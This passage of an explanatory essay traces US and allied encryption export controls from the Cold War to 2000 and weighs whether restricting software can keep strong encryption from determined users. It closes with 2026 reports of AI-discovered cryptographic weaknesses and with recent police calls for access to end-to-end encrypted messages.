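# Can restricting encryption software stop determined users? The record of export controls and the crypto wars

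## Encryption, key length and the export rules up to 2000

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers, medical records, phone calls and most web browsing. It also protects the messages of criminals, spies and foreign armies, so governments have tried since at least the early Cold War to limit who can obtain encryption they cannot break. They have used export licences, schemes in which a third party holds a copy of the keys, blocks on particular services and orders to companies. These limits became publicly disputed in the 1970s, when businesses and universities began working on encryption, which until then had been almost entirely a military subject.

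The fullest record comes from the United States, where companies needed the government's permission to sell strong encryption abroad for about fifty years after the Second World War. The fights over that policy in the 1990s became known as the "crypto wars". Critics argued that nobody can recall software once it is published, and that determined users would get strong encryption anyway. Determined users here means people, groups or states willing to spend money, make an effort or give up convenience for encryption that others cannot read. Defenders answered that controls could still delay or weaken the encryption most people use. A third argument was that weakened encryption harms the law-abiding people who rely on it.

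### Ciphers, keys and code

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into gibberish and back. Designers usually publish their ciphers so that other experts can look for flaws, so the secrecy has to come from the key, a long number that the user feeds into the cipher along with the message. Encrypting the same message with a different key produces different gibberish. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a January 2001 briefing for members of Congress, gave the usual key length as 40 to 128 bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1.

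In a secret-key system the sender and the recipient hold the same key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. Public-key encryption removes that difficulty. Each user has two mathematically linked keys, one published and one private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely over an open network, which is how a shop's website can take a card number from a new customer. Public-key methods are slow, so most software uses them only at the start, to agree on a fresh secret key, and then encrypts the message with a secret-key cipher. An attacker can target either stage, and export officials set limits on both.

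Programmers write software as source code, text that a trained person can read and change. A tool called a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer can run but people can barely read or alter. Anyone who has the source code and the right tools can build the working program and also lengthen its keys. Most software companies of the 1990s sold object code and kept the source secret, while open-source projects published their source code.

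It also matters who holds the keys. Ordinary webmail is encrypted on its way to the provider, but the provider can read it on arrival and hand it to the police. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the provider cannot read the message. The messaging apps WhatsApp and Signal work like this without the user having to choose it, which makes it default encryption as well. Recent disputes are largely about end-to-end encryption, while those of the 1990s were mostly about how long a key could be.

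### What key length means

If a cipher has no flaw, an attacker who intercepts a message can do no better than try one key after another until readable text appears. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work. A 40-bit key has 2 to the power of 40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, so an attacker who can test a trillion keys a second can try them all in about 1.1 seconds. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, which multiplies the work by 65,536 and increases the time to about 20 hours.

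| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a trillion a second | Where the length turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about 1 second | Products that US firms could easily export from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 20 hours | DES, the US government's standard cipher of 1977 |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 7 months | Limit for mass-market products in a 1998 agreement among 33 countries |
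| 80 bits | 1.2 trillion trillion | 38,000 years | The Clipper chip, which the White House proposed in 1993 |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | some 10 billion billion years | What many customers expected by the late 1990s |

On average the attacker finds the key halfway through the search, which makes little difference to these figures. The speed of the computers matters more. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimated that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in a month or so by the crudest methods. (Whitfield Diffie is one of the inventors of public-key encryption; he and Susan Landau then worked at the computer maker Sun Microsystems.) A month for 40 bits is about 400,000 keys a second. At that rate one machine would have needed more than 5,000 years to try every 56-bit key, though an agency with thousands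 of machines would have needed far less time.

Strong encryption, in the strict sense, is encryption that no known attacker, including a government, can break by computation in a useful time. People in the 1990s often used the term more loosely. *Export Controls* (1996) applied it to anything stronger than the 40-bit products. ThatText is a chapter of a study that Congress requested from the National Research Council, the country's main scientific advisory body.

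Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys to be equally secure, because an attacker can exploit the mathematical link between a public key and its private key instead of trying every possible key. In RSA, the best-known public-key system, that means finding the two prime numbers whose product is the published number, or modulus. This is hard, but far quicker than trying every key of the same length. Diffie and Landau treated a 64-bit secret key as roughly equal to a 650-bit public key. By that estimate, the 512-bit public keys that appear in the US rules were weaker than a 64-bit secret key.

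### Munitions and dual-use goods

The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes how American export controls began in wartime and continued in peacetime. Congress first gave the President power over trade with enemy countries in 1917, and the Export Control Act of 1949 extended broad licensing powers into peacetime. Armies and governments were almost the only customers for encryption in those years, so officials put all of it, whatever its purpose, on the US Munitions List, the register of military goods.

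The State Department ran that list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department ran a second list, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for "dual-use" goods with civilian and military uses, such as vehicles and aircraft. ITAR covered encryption equipment and software that could keep information confidential, and "technical data" about them. Giving such data to a foreigner counted as an export even inside the United States, so a talk at a domestic conference could in principle need a licence.

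To sell an encryption product abroad, a company applied to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls and named the product and the actual customer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for intelligence, advised on the application. The company could not export the product until the office approved, and the office had no deadline. It could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and no court could review the refusal. The office could also ignore foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get an equivalent product from another country.

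An export licence covered a particular foreign recipient and a set of permitted uses. The seller had to write those limits into the sales contract, usually with a ban on passing the product to anyone else, and risked criminal and civil penalties for failing to take reasonable steps to enforce the contract. Diffie and Landau describe two practical problems with licensing. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business allowed for buying even a large computer system. Much software also reached its users through resellers, who might not know who the final buyers were or might not want to tell the manufacturer.

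By contrast, according to the National Research Council, the Commerce Department had 120 days to decide on an application, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had a legal duty to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. Exporters could challenge its decisions before a judge, and for many goods they needed no prior approval. A company with an encryption product therefore wanted it on the Commerce list, and could ask the State Department to move it there through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction. After the move, the government reviewed the product once instead of at every sale.

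Until 1983 every encryption export needed its own licence from the State Department. The department began to loosen the rules that year with distribution licences, which let a company ship to many users under one approval. By 1990 the Commerce Department had taken over control of all products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering and did not hide anything. Encryption built solely for banking or money transactions could use keys of any length. Foreign branches of American companies, and banks of any nationality, could generally get a State Department licence to use stronger products internally. General-purpose software that kept ordinary people's messages secret remained hard to export.

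### Public ciphers and the 40-bit limit, 1976 to 1992

By then encryption had stopped being a military speciality. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a secret-key cipher for unclassified government data, and also recommended it to businesses.

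IBM's original design for DES had a 128-bit key, but the standard had a 56-bit key. The NSA had recommended changes to the design, so many people suspected the agency of weakening it on purpose. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. Some of the NSA's suggestions seem to have strengthened DES against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew, although the shorter key did weaken it. The National Research Council notes that by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. Anyone in the United States could buy them, but for export DES remained a munition in most cases, even though it was a published government standard.

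In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on export terms for mass-market programs. Accounts differ on who made the agreement. According to a chronology that the National Research Council took from the NSA, it was made with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body. Diffie and Landau name the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, the company that owned the two ciphers involved, RC2 and RC4. Both ciphers were trade secrets, unlike DES.

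A program qualified for the Commerce list automatically if it met these terms:

- It encrypted data with RC2 or RC4 and a key of 40 bits.
- If it contained both ciphers, it never ran the same data through one and then the other.
- It exchanged keys with a public-key method whose modulus was no longer than 512 bits, a secret-key method of no more than 64 bits, or both.
- Neither the user nor another program could alter the encryption or the handling of keys.

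To check compliance, the State Department sent the company sample data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result, which the department compared with the correct answer. The department published the terms in October 1992 in its newsletter *Defense Trade News*, not in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations. Officials could therefore change them without asking for public comment.

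Products built to this formula became known as "export-grade". State generally moved other 40-bit products to the Commerce list too, whatever cipher they used, but decided each case separately. It usually moved only the object code and kept the source code, which a buyer could have modified to use longer keys, on the Munitions List. PGP, a free email program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, was already circulating with keys far longer than the rules allowed.

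### From Clipper to the rules of January 2000

On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let government agencies hold a copy of the key, an arrangement called key escrow. Most of the government's later offers to industry in the 1990s included some version of this condition, under the name "key recovery".

The largest administrative change came on 15 November 1996, when President Bill Clinton ordered the transfer of all encryption not specifically designed for military use from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) attached conditions that kept much of the old regime in place. He set aside the requirement to weigh foreign availability, on the ground that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available"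 from other countries. He gave the Justice Department a vote on the committees that reviewed licences. He also declared that the government controlled encryption software because of what it did, not because of any information it might contain.

The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office in charge of licensing, then published the detailed rule on 30 December in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). For two years, exporters could sell 56-bit products abroad without key recovery, after a single review, if they committed to building or marketing products that had it. A company had to submit a business plan with explicit milestones, and the bureau renewed the permission every six months only if the company was keeping to the plan. Products that already gave officials a way to read the data, under legal authority and without the user's knowledge,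 could have keys of any length.

Under the same rule, a printed book of encryption source code needed no licence, but the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM did, even if anyone could already get it. The bureau reserved the option of controlling printed code that a computer could scan. By then, litigants were challenging such controls in court as a restraint on free speech.

In September 1998, before the two years had run out, the government stopped requiring exporters of 56-bit products to promise key recovery. It allowed these exports after a one-time review to every country not under embargo or on the list of state supporters of terrorism. It also let companies send encryption of any strength to their own foreign subsidiaries, and extended the banks' favourable treatment to insurers, medical users and, with some restrictions, online merchants.

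Other governments had such controls too. During the Cold War the United States coordinated its export policy with most of western Europe, Japan and other allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), set up in 1949. CoCom mainly aimed to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, though sales between members could also need a licence. After the Cold War it was replaced by a looser body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 33 members included Russia and former members of the Warsaw Pact. Members agree on a common list of controlled goods, but each decides on its own exports.

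Wassenaar's list at first exempted mass-market encryption software. In December 1998, after American lobbying, the members limited the exemption to products with keys of up to 64 bits and left those with longer keys to each country's own licensing system. National practice still varied widely. Denmark had no controls on encryption, while France had relatively strict ones, even on domestic use.

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that key length would no longer determine whether a product could be exported. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into force on 14 January 2000. American firms could sell encryption of any key length to individuals, companies and other private customers anywhere except the seven countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Most new products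 still needed one technical review, but an exporter who had heard nothing after 30 days could start shipping to private customers.

Exporters could sell "retail" encryption to any customer, including foreign governments. Retail broadly meant products on wide sale that did not need substantial support from the supplier. Exporters still needed a licence to sell any other encryption to a foreign government. Diffie and Landau point out that equipment for protecting large communications networks fell outside the retail category, and that national communication systems are the main target of American signals intelligence.

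The bureau wrote a separate provision for source code, partly with open-source software in mind. Programmers could post encryption source code on the internet without review if they sent the bureau the address or a copy by the time of posting. If someone in an embargoed country then downloaded the code, the posting alone did not count as knowingly exporting to that country.

In June 2000 the European Union's governments agreed to end encryption export controls among themselves and with close trading partners. The Clinton administration responded in July. Its October regulations generally removed the 30-day wait for sales to 23 countries, including the EU's members, and stopped distinguishing between government and private buyers there, according to a Congressional Research Service summary from a few months later.

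As of 2026, the Commerce office, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, still requires a licence to export controlled encryption to any country except Canada, but most products can be exported without one under a standing exception. Mass-market products are no longer subject to these encryption controls once the exporter or the bureau has classified them. Publicly available source code is exempt, and its publisher has to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography".

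## The argument that published encryption cannot be contained

Philip Zimmermann released PGP in the United States as free software in June 1991. A Senate bill at the time contained a resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should build in a way for the government to read messages, and he wanted people to have the program before strong encryption could become illegal. He gave his reasons in an essay in the user's guide. Living Internet's *Pretty Good Privacy (PGP)* quotes its best-known line: "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." He wrote that spy agencies, big arms and drug traffickers, defence contractors and oil companies already had good encryption, while most ordinary people had none they could afford.

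That line predicts that outlaws will keep their encryption whatever the law says and that everyone else will lose theirs. The argument that published encryption cannot be contained depends only on the first prediction. The second implies that a ban would work on most people.

In June 1996, Zimmermann told a Senate subcommittee that knowledge of cryptography had spread so far that export controls were "no longer effective at controlling the spread of this technology" (Zimmermann 1996, *Zimmermann's Senate testimony*). He had written PGP from published research, and he argued that someone else would have done so if he had not: "This could have popped up anywhere, and spread." He compared stopping the spread to trying to legislate the tides. He had an interest in the outcome, since he chaired a new company that sold encryption and was speaking in favor of a bill to loosen the export rules.

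The cypherpunks, a loose community of programmers who met on a mailing list from 1992, wanted to protect privacy by writing software and giving it away. Eric Hughes, a founder, argued in a 1993 manifesto that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system, and that laws against cryptography reach only as far as a nation's borders. In *Forward to PGP User's Guide by Phil Zimmerman*, John Perry Barlow enjoyed the fact that one author "on a tight budget" had frightened an agency that took half a century and uncounted billions to build. Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought PGP might eventually shatter the national security state, but the NSA still exists.

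Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, made a more technical case in 1998 with a method he called chaffing and winnowing. The sender splits a message into small numbered pieces and gives each one a tag that proves who sent it. The tag is computed from the piece and a key that the recipient also holds. Someone then mixes in false pieces with wrong tags. If the fifth bit of the message is a 1, for instance, an eavesdropper sees both a 1 and a 0 for position five and cannot tell which tag is right. The recipient checks the tags and discards the false pieces.

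Nobody in this procedure encrypts anything. The sender uses only an authentication tool, which American export rules treated leniently. Rivest concluded that a government could not control secrecy by controlling encryption alone. It would also have to control authentication, which electronic commerce depends on. The simplest form of the method is inefficient because every bit carries its own tag, but it shows how hard it is to write a legal definition that covers every way of keeping a secret.

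The National Research Council considered what could be done if a foreign buyer broke the terms of an export licence. The United States could prosecute, seize the buyer's American assets, refuse further exports or ask the buyer's own government for help, and the seller could sue for breach of contract. The council called these remedies "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow", though officials did use them. All of them require an identifiable buyer, and most work only if that buyer has something to lose. They are of little use against an unidentified person who copies a free program from a server in a third country.

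### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. The method is public knowledge.
2. Copies of a program cost almost nothing and are perfect.
3. One copy abroad can seed all the others.
4. Some country or volunteer will always supply the program.
5. A determined user will look for it.
6. Such a user will ignore a ban.

If all six hold, no restriction on software can keep encryption from a determined user.

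The first three are facts about software and published research, and they are hard to dispute. Anyone could read the DES standard, and academic journals had carried the main public-key methods since the late 1970s. Even RC2 and RC4, ciphers that a company had kept as trade secrets, had appeared on the internet by 1996, the National Research Council noted. Software also differs from most other goods under export control because the recipient can copy it. Each machine tool has to be manufactured and shipped, so officials can count the units and inspect the crates. With a program, they have to stop the first copy from leaving, because the recipient can make the rest.

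However, somebody still has to do considerable work to turn a published method into a usable program. PGP appeared fifteen years after Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. In a preface to the program's source code, Zimmermann says he first wrote its library for arithmetic on very large numbers in late 1986, nearly five years before the release. He also writes in an essay that most people went without such a program until he created PGP.

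The claim that someone will always supply the program is a prediction about how people and governments will behave. The history of PGP supports it, since engineers around the world rewrote the program after 1991 until very little of Zimmermann's original code remained. So do surveys from the 1990s, which found encryption products on sale in many countries. One willing country or a few unpaid programmers would be enough to make the prediction true, and the Wassenaar Arrangement can leave such suppliers available even if every member complies with it.

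The claim that determined users will look for encryption is true by definition, so it cannot be used to work out how many criminals or foreign officials are determined. If most of the people a government wants to overhear are careless, the argument can be correct and still apply to few of them.

Some determined users are more likely than others to ignore a ban. A foreign army is not subject to American law, and a drug trafficker already breaks it. A foreign bank or a multinational manufacturer may be determined enough to spend heavily on encryption and still obey the rules, because it has auditors, contracts and American assets that a court could seize. The remedies that the National Research Council listed can work well against such organisations.

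### Four meanings of "stop"

A government that restricts encryption might have any of four aims: to deny people the tool, delay its spread, lower the quality of the encryption they use, or make its users conspicuous. The containment argument, if sound, rules out only the first.

American officials had promised little more than delay. The National Research Council concluded, partly from talking to senior officials, that the export controls were meant mainly to slow the worldwide spread of strong encryption and to give the government a way to watch and influence what companies built. Senior intelligence officials already believed that software could not be contained forever, and they accepted that their ability to intercept communications would decline in the long run.

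None of the six premises includes a date. "Some country or volunteer will always supply it" would be true whether the supply came next week or in ten years. That difference could matter a great deal to an agency that reads foreign messages every day. Only evidence can show whether the controls delayed the supply.

People often use weaker encryption than the best they could get. They may stay with whatever came with their computer. Both parties to a conversation also need the software, so a smuggler with an excellent program can't use it to protect messages to a supplier who hasn't installed it. A control that keeps strong encryption out of ordinary products can therefore expose some of a determined user's conversations, even if he has strong encryption himself.

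In the essay that contains the line about outlaws, Zimmermann asked readers to imagine a country where everyone thought law-abiding people should send their mail on postcards, so that anyone who used an envelope would draw suspicion. He wanted everybody to encrypt routinely so that no one stood out, and thirty years after PGP's release Zimmermann (2021) was still calling for "the ubiquitous adoption of end-to-end encryption". Making a program available to everyone does not ensure that everyone uses it. If only a few people do, an eavesdropper who cannot read their messages can often still see that they are using encryption, when, and with whom, which gives a police force with limited staff a useful list of users.

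### Whether available encryption is strong

The argument also rests on the unstated premise that the encryption a determined user finds is strong and that he uses it correctly. If either part is false, the government can read his messages even though he has the software.

Zimmermann's own testimony contained a good counterexample, DES. Programmers anywhere could build it into their products, but he told the senators it was "effectively dead" for serious security. He cited a design that Michael Wiener, of the Canadian company Northern Telecom, had presented in 1993. Wiener had designed and tested a chip that would cost $10.50 to make and could try about 50 million DES keys a second. A machine with 57,000 of these chips would cost about $1 million and try every key in seven hours. A $100 million machine would find a key in two minutes on average. Nobody could have stopped a foreign ministry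 from using DES in 1993, but DES would have given it little protection from a rich government.

PGP also had this kind of trouble. The first version scrambled messages with a cipher Zimmermann had designed himself. Within months another cryptographer pointed out serious flaws in it, and the next major version used a different cipher. For people who got a copy in the first weeks, the encryption they had obtained against the government's wishes was not strong. Criminals and militants who wrote their own tools have made similar mistakes.

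Users cannot easily check for themselves whether encryption is secure. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind today's public-key encryption are hard. People trust them because many experts have tried and failed to solve them. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that mathematicians have studied factoring, the problem behind RSA, for about 350 years. Govind Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026) that the assumptions about these problems' difficulty were shaky and that AI might break them.

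### The discoveries of late 2026

Three months later it emerged that this had partly happened. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". As Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026), the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

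Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the finding the next day. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the Centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which he thought would remain a matter for national security agencies.

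Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies are not publishing their methods. These findings differ from those in Anthropic's papers of 30 November on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Bellovin judged that the lattice result had little immediate practical relevance without an impossibly large quantum computer.

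With no official list, outsiders worked from the NSA's guidance. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and did not flag RSA. Elliptic curves are a family of public-key methods with shorter keys than RSA, and the 256-bit versions protect much of the web. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred that the 256-bit versions are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies reported no major advance in quantum hardware.

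Bellovin reached a similar view about some curves. Matthew Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, urged some caution. The NSA usually recommends one algorithm in each family, so an algorithm's absence from its list does not in itself mean that it is insecure. As of 7 December 2026, the agencies had not said which methods are affected.

If Valsorda is right, people worldwide have been using freely available encryption that they had good reason to think was strong, and at least two companies and two governments now know a way to attack it. Replacing the software will protect new messages but not those an eavesdropper has already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now, hoping to read it later.

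Software is hard to recall, so old copies stay in circulation with their flaws, which puts their users at risk. Whitehouse said that people who use reputable online services, or devices that update automatically, would get the stronger encryption without doing anything. Someone who avoids those services and uses a program from an obscure archive will have to hear about a flaw and fix it himself.

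The news limits the containment argument but does not overturn it, because the replacements are public too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in those standards, and it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch to them. Christopher Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST seems to be referring to the published lattice papers, not the secret findings. However, Anthropic and OpenAI say that the secret findings do not affect the post-quantum standards either. A determined user who switches can therefore still get encryption that no one is known to be able to break.

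The American government is now considering controls on codebreaking research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important findings. Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

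This is a weaker version of the old argument because the attacks are unpublished, so no one can simply copy them. It depends on whether others will find them independently, as two American companies already have. According to one of Reuters' sources, the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones.

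## The argument that controls need only slow ordinary use

Supporters of export controls make their best case when they concede that a foreign army or a clever criminal will get strong encryption anyway. They can then argue that most people whose messages a government wants to read are less careful, and that a policy is worth having if it keeps those people's messages readable for a few more years.

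### Delay and influence

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) identified two aims, to delay strong encryption and to influence what companies built, and the export licence served both. To sell abroad, a company had to show the government in detail what its product could do. It also learned which designs the government would approve, and had good reason to build those.

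Export controls also influenced products sold inside the United States, where no law limited encryption. American technology companies made about half their sales to foreign customers, and many did not want the expense of marketing and supporting two versions of a product. Diffie and Landau add that selling a more secure version at home was awkward for a company because it showed foreign customers that they were not getting its best product.

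Since officials expected to lose access eventually, they could only measure success in time gained. Suppose that most foreign offices would have encrypted their messages by 1995 without controls, and that controls delayed this until 1999. The offices would still have ended up with encryption, but the NSA would have had four more years of readable traffic. The sale of strong products in a dozen countries in 1996 would not disprove such a delay, because few people might yet have been using them.

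Supporters of the controls pointed out in the mid-1990s that much of the traffic intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted and that American products dominated the market. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose software with encryption from foreign manufacturers. The council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption to some extent, though Americans, who could buy what they liked, hardly used it either.

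The argument does not apply to major powers, as the council acknowledged. They generally used their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice, and American export rules could not restrict it. Delay could help the NSA only with the many other governments, companies and individuals that bought ordinary products.

### Why large vendors mattered more than criminals

Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, was one of the participants Jarvis and Martin interviewed in early 2021 for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. He recalled that the agency knew criminals, terrorists and Philip Zimmermann "will all be able to write their own crypto", but he did not think this worried it much. He said the NSA would have accepted a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever try to write an encryption program, because it believed any small company would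 make mistakes it could exploit. PGP, he said, was too little used to be dangerous by itself, "but it was the beginning."

Baker was speaking more than 25 years later about a policy he had defended, but Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security and fought the controls, remembered much the same attitude. He said some officials were happy to let amateurs do what they liked because "they'll never get it right". Bidzos sold encryption to software companies, so he also had a reason to think poorly of homemade code. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's interagency committee on encryption, said the threat to intelligence came much more from commercial products.

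The National Research Council found many mistakes when it read the brochures and manuals of foreign encryption products. A Danish product used DES but made the user type the key as eight ordinary characters. If the user chose only lower-case letters, there were about 209 billion possible keys, a fifth as many as in the 40-bit products that American firms could easily export. An Israeli product let users set the minimum key length to zero, and its maker supplied a "super-password". One British company advised each customer to use a single master key for the whole organisation.

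The makers had described these faults in their own sales material, so the council thought there were probably more. It had no reason to believe that specialist American security products were better. A famous name did not guarantee good encryption either. In 1995, a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography tried eight popular American programs for the Macintosh and opened the protected files of four of them within two hours. Large vendors did have one lasting advantage, which was that more people examined their products, so someone was more likely to notice a flaw and get it fixed.

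The controls also determined what most people used. A free encryption program from the internet was usually a separate tool that the user had to find, install and remember to run. Companies, which bought most of the software that spread widely, were reluctant to depend on a program without an established firm behind it. The council noted that anyone who opposed the spread of good encryption could also post programs with hidden weaknesses under a false name.

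Americans could buy a boxed copy of Netscape's web browser with strong encryption, but far more used the version on the internet because it was much easier to get. That version had only export-grade encryption because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft was about to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers would be allowed to replace it with a stronger one, but the council expected that many would not bother.

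A large vendor is also easier to regulate than a volunteer, because it has offices, revenue and a reputation to protect. Controls on Microsoft and Netscape could therefore affect millions of users, including many suspects, even if nobody could control Zimmermann.

The NSA's low opinion of small developers has held up less well than its concern about large ones. A small team today can use encryption from a free library maintained by specialists, instead of inventing a cipher as Zimmermann did for the first PGP. It can still make mistakes in handling keys, but has fewer opportunities to do so.

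### Picking messages out of the traffic

Diffie and Landau explain another reason intelligence agencies cared about ordinary users. An agency that taps a busy international link cannot keep everything that passes along it, and its equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether to record a message. The equipment can search a readable message for a name or a phrase, for example, but it can't do this if the message is encrypted.

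The agency can easily record every encrypted message when very few people encrypt. Encryption then marks a message as interesting, and analysts can try to break it later. If many people encrypt, the same rule fills the agency's disks with ordinary personal and business messages, and a determined user's message becomes one of millions that look alike.

Even weak encryption hinders interception, because the equipment has to select messages before anyone has decrypted them. Diffie and Landau thought that 40-bit encryption on even a few per cent of the world's communications would have been "a formidable barrier to signals intelligence".

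The size of the barrier would have depended on the agency's hardware. *Encryption* (1993), a briefing the FBI prepared with the NSA and the Justice Department for the National Security Council, put 1992 email traffic at nearly 15 billion messages, or about 41 million a day. Suppose senders had encrypted 5% of them, about 2 million a day, each with a different 40-bit key. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used an $83,000 graphics computer to try 40-bit keys at about 830,000 a second. At that speed one message takes nearly eight days on average, so an agency would need some 16 million such computers to keep up.

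Purpose-built machines give a very different result. If engineers could have adapted Michael Wiener's $1 million design for attacking DES to 40-bit ciphers at the same speed, five machines would have been enough. With 56-bit keys, the agency would have needed about 300,000 machines, at a cost of $300 billion. These rough figures leave out the work of getting every encrypted message to the machines. They suggest that 40-bit encryption would have inconvenienced a rich agency and stopped a poor one, while 56-bit encryption in common use would have defeated bulk collection by either.

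According to this argument, an agency benefits when ordinary people send unencrypted messages, even if it has no interest in reading them, because the few encrypted messages then stand out. Zimmermann used the same reasoning to defend widespread encryption, arguing that if everyone sent postcards, a person who used an envelope would draw suspicion.

### The police version

Detectives with a wiretap order already know whose messages they want, so they seldom have this problem of selection. They need to be able to read those messages. The police version of the argument is therefore that most suspects use whatever their phone or computer provides.

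The FBI began with a broader demand. In a classified 1992 report, which Jarvis and Martin quote, it warned that unregulated use of excellent cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". The bureau wanted police to be able to decrypt communications as they happened, and to prohibit encryption that did not allow this. The 1993 briefing said that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into all encryption products", and called for a law to ensure this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, later obtained the briefing under the Freedom of Information Act.

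The FBI's demand makes more sense if "all" meant all commercial products, rather than every program that anyone could write or download. No law could control every such program, and PGP had already been abroad for more than a year. A suspect who learned that the police could listen in on one brand of secure telephone could buy another, so the law would have to cover every brand on sale. It could then work on everyone who used only commercial products.

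The magazine article *Of Bytes and Rights* (Brody, 1992) cites Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International, who said that even allies of law enforcement admitted that public demand would eventually make encryption widespread. The police would then have to find ways of catching criminals without tapping their calls.

By the end of the decade the FBI was worried that encryption was becoming easier to use. *Encryption* (1999), a paper from the FBI's laboratory division, reported that the team examining seized computers had seen the share of its cases with encryption or password protection rise from 2% to about 20% in four years. The bureau expected another large increase from Windows 2000, which would let any user encrypt files by "point and click".

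Those figures support the argument about defaults quite well. PGP had been free for eight years, yet about 80% of the cases involved neither encryption nor a password. But the share that involved one or the other had grown tenfold while the export controls were still in force, so the police could not count for long on suspects leaving their data unprotected.

Since then, encryption has become the default. The European Commission cites studies in which about 70% of popular chat platforms offered end-to-end encryption and 86% of the top 13 apps applied it by default. A suspect who had to seek out encryption in the 1990s would now have to take steps to avoid it. Police who once wanted to delay encryption in ordinary products now want companies to change products that people already have.

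Europol, the European Union's police agency, made that request in its 2025 assessment of internet crime. According to TechRadar's *Europol doesn't only want an encryption backdoor, but also your metadata*, the agency said criminals were increasingly using end-to-end encrypted apps and called for "lawful access by design", meaning that providers should build in a way for authorities to read messages. In its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026), Europol describes criminal use of such platforms as widespread and says it makes suspects harder to identify and evidence harder to confirm. It also reports that criminals use decentralised systems, which have no single provider to receive an order.

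The FBI's recent public language has been milder. In his May budget testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2026), the FBI director mentioned encrypted chat applications among the places where domestic terrorists recruit and plan. He asked for money and staff, but not for access to encrypted messages.

Police have good examples of dangerous people using ordinary apps. Khalid Masood sent a document entitled "Jihad" to many of his contacts over WhatsApp and iMessage shortly before he carried out a terrorist attack in London in 2017. Such examples don't show how common this is, and according to Computer Weekly's *Europol seeks evidence of encryption on crime enforcement*, a European Commission working group found that police had struggled to quantify the problem because they had not been able to collect the data. The claim that most suspects use ordinary apps is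 therefore an inference, though a plausible one given how many other people use them.

### How many suspects would switch

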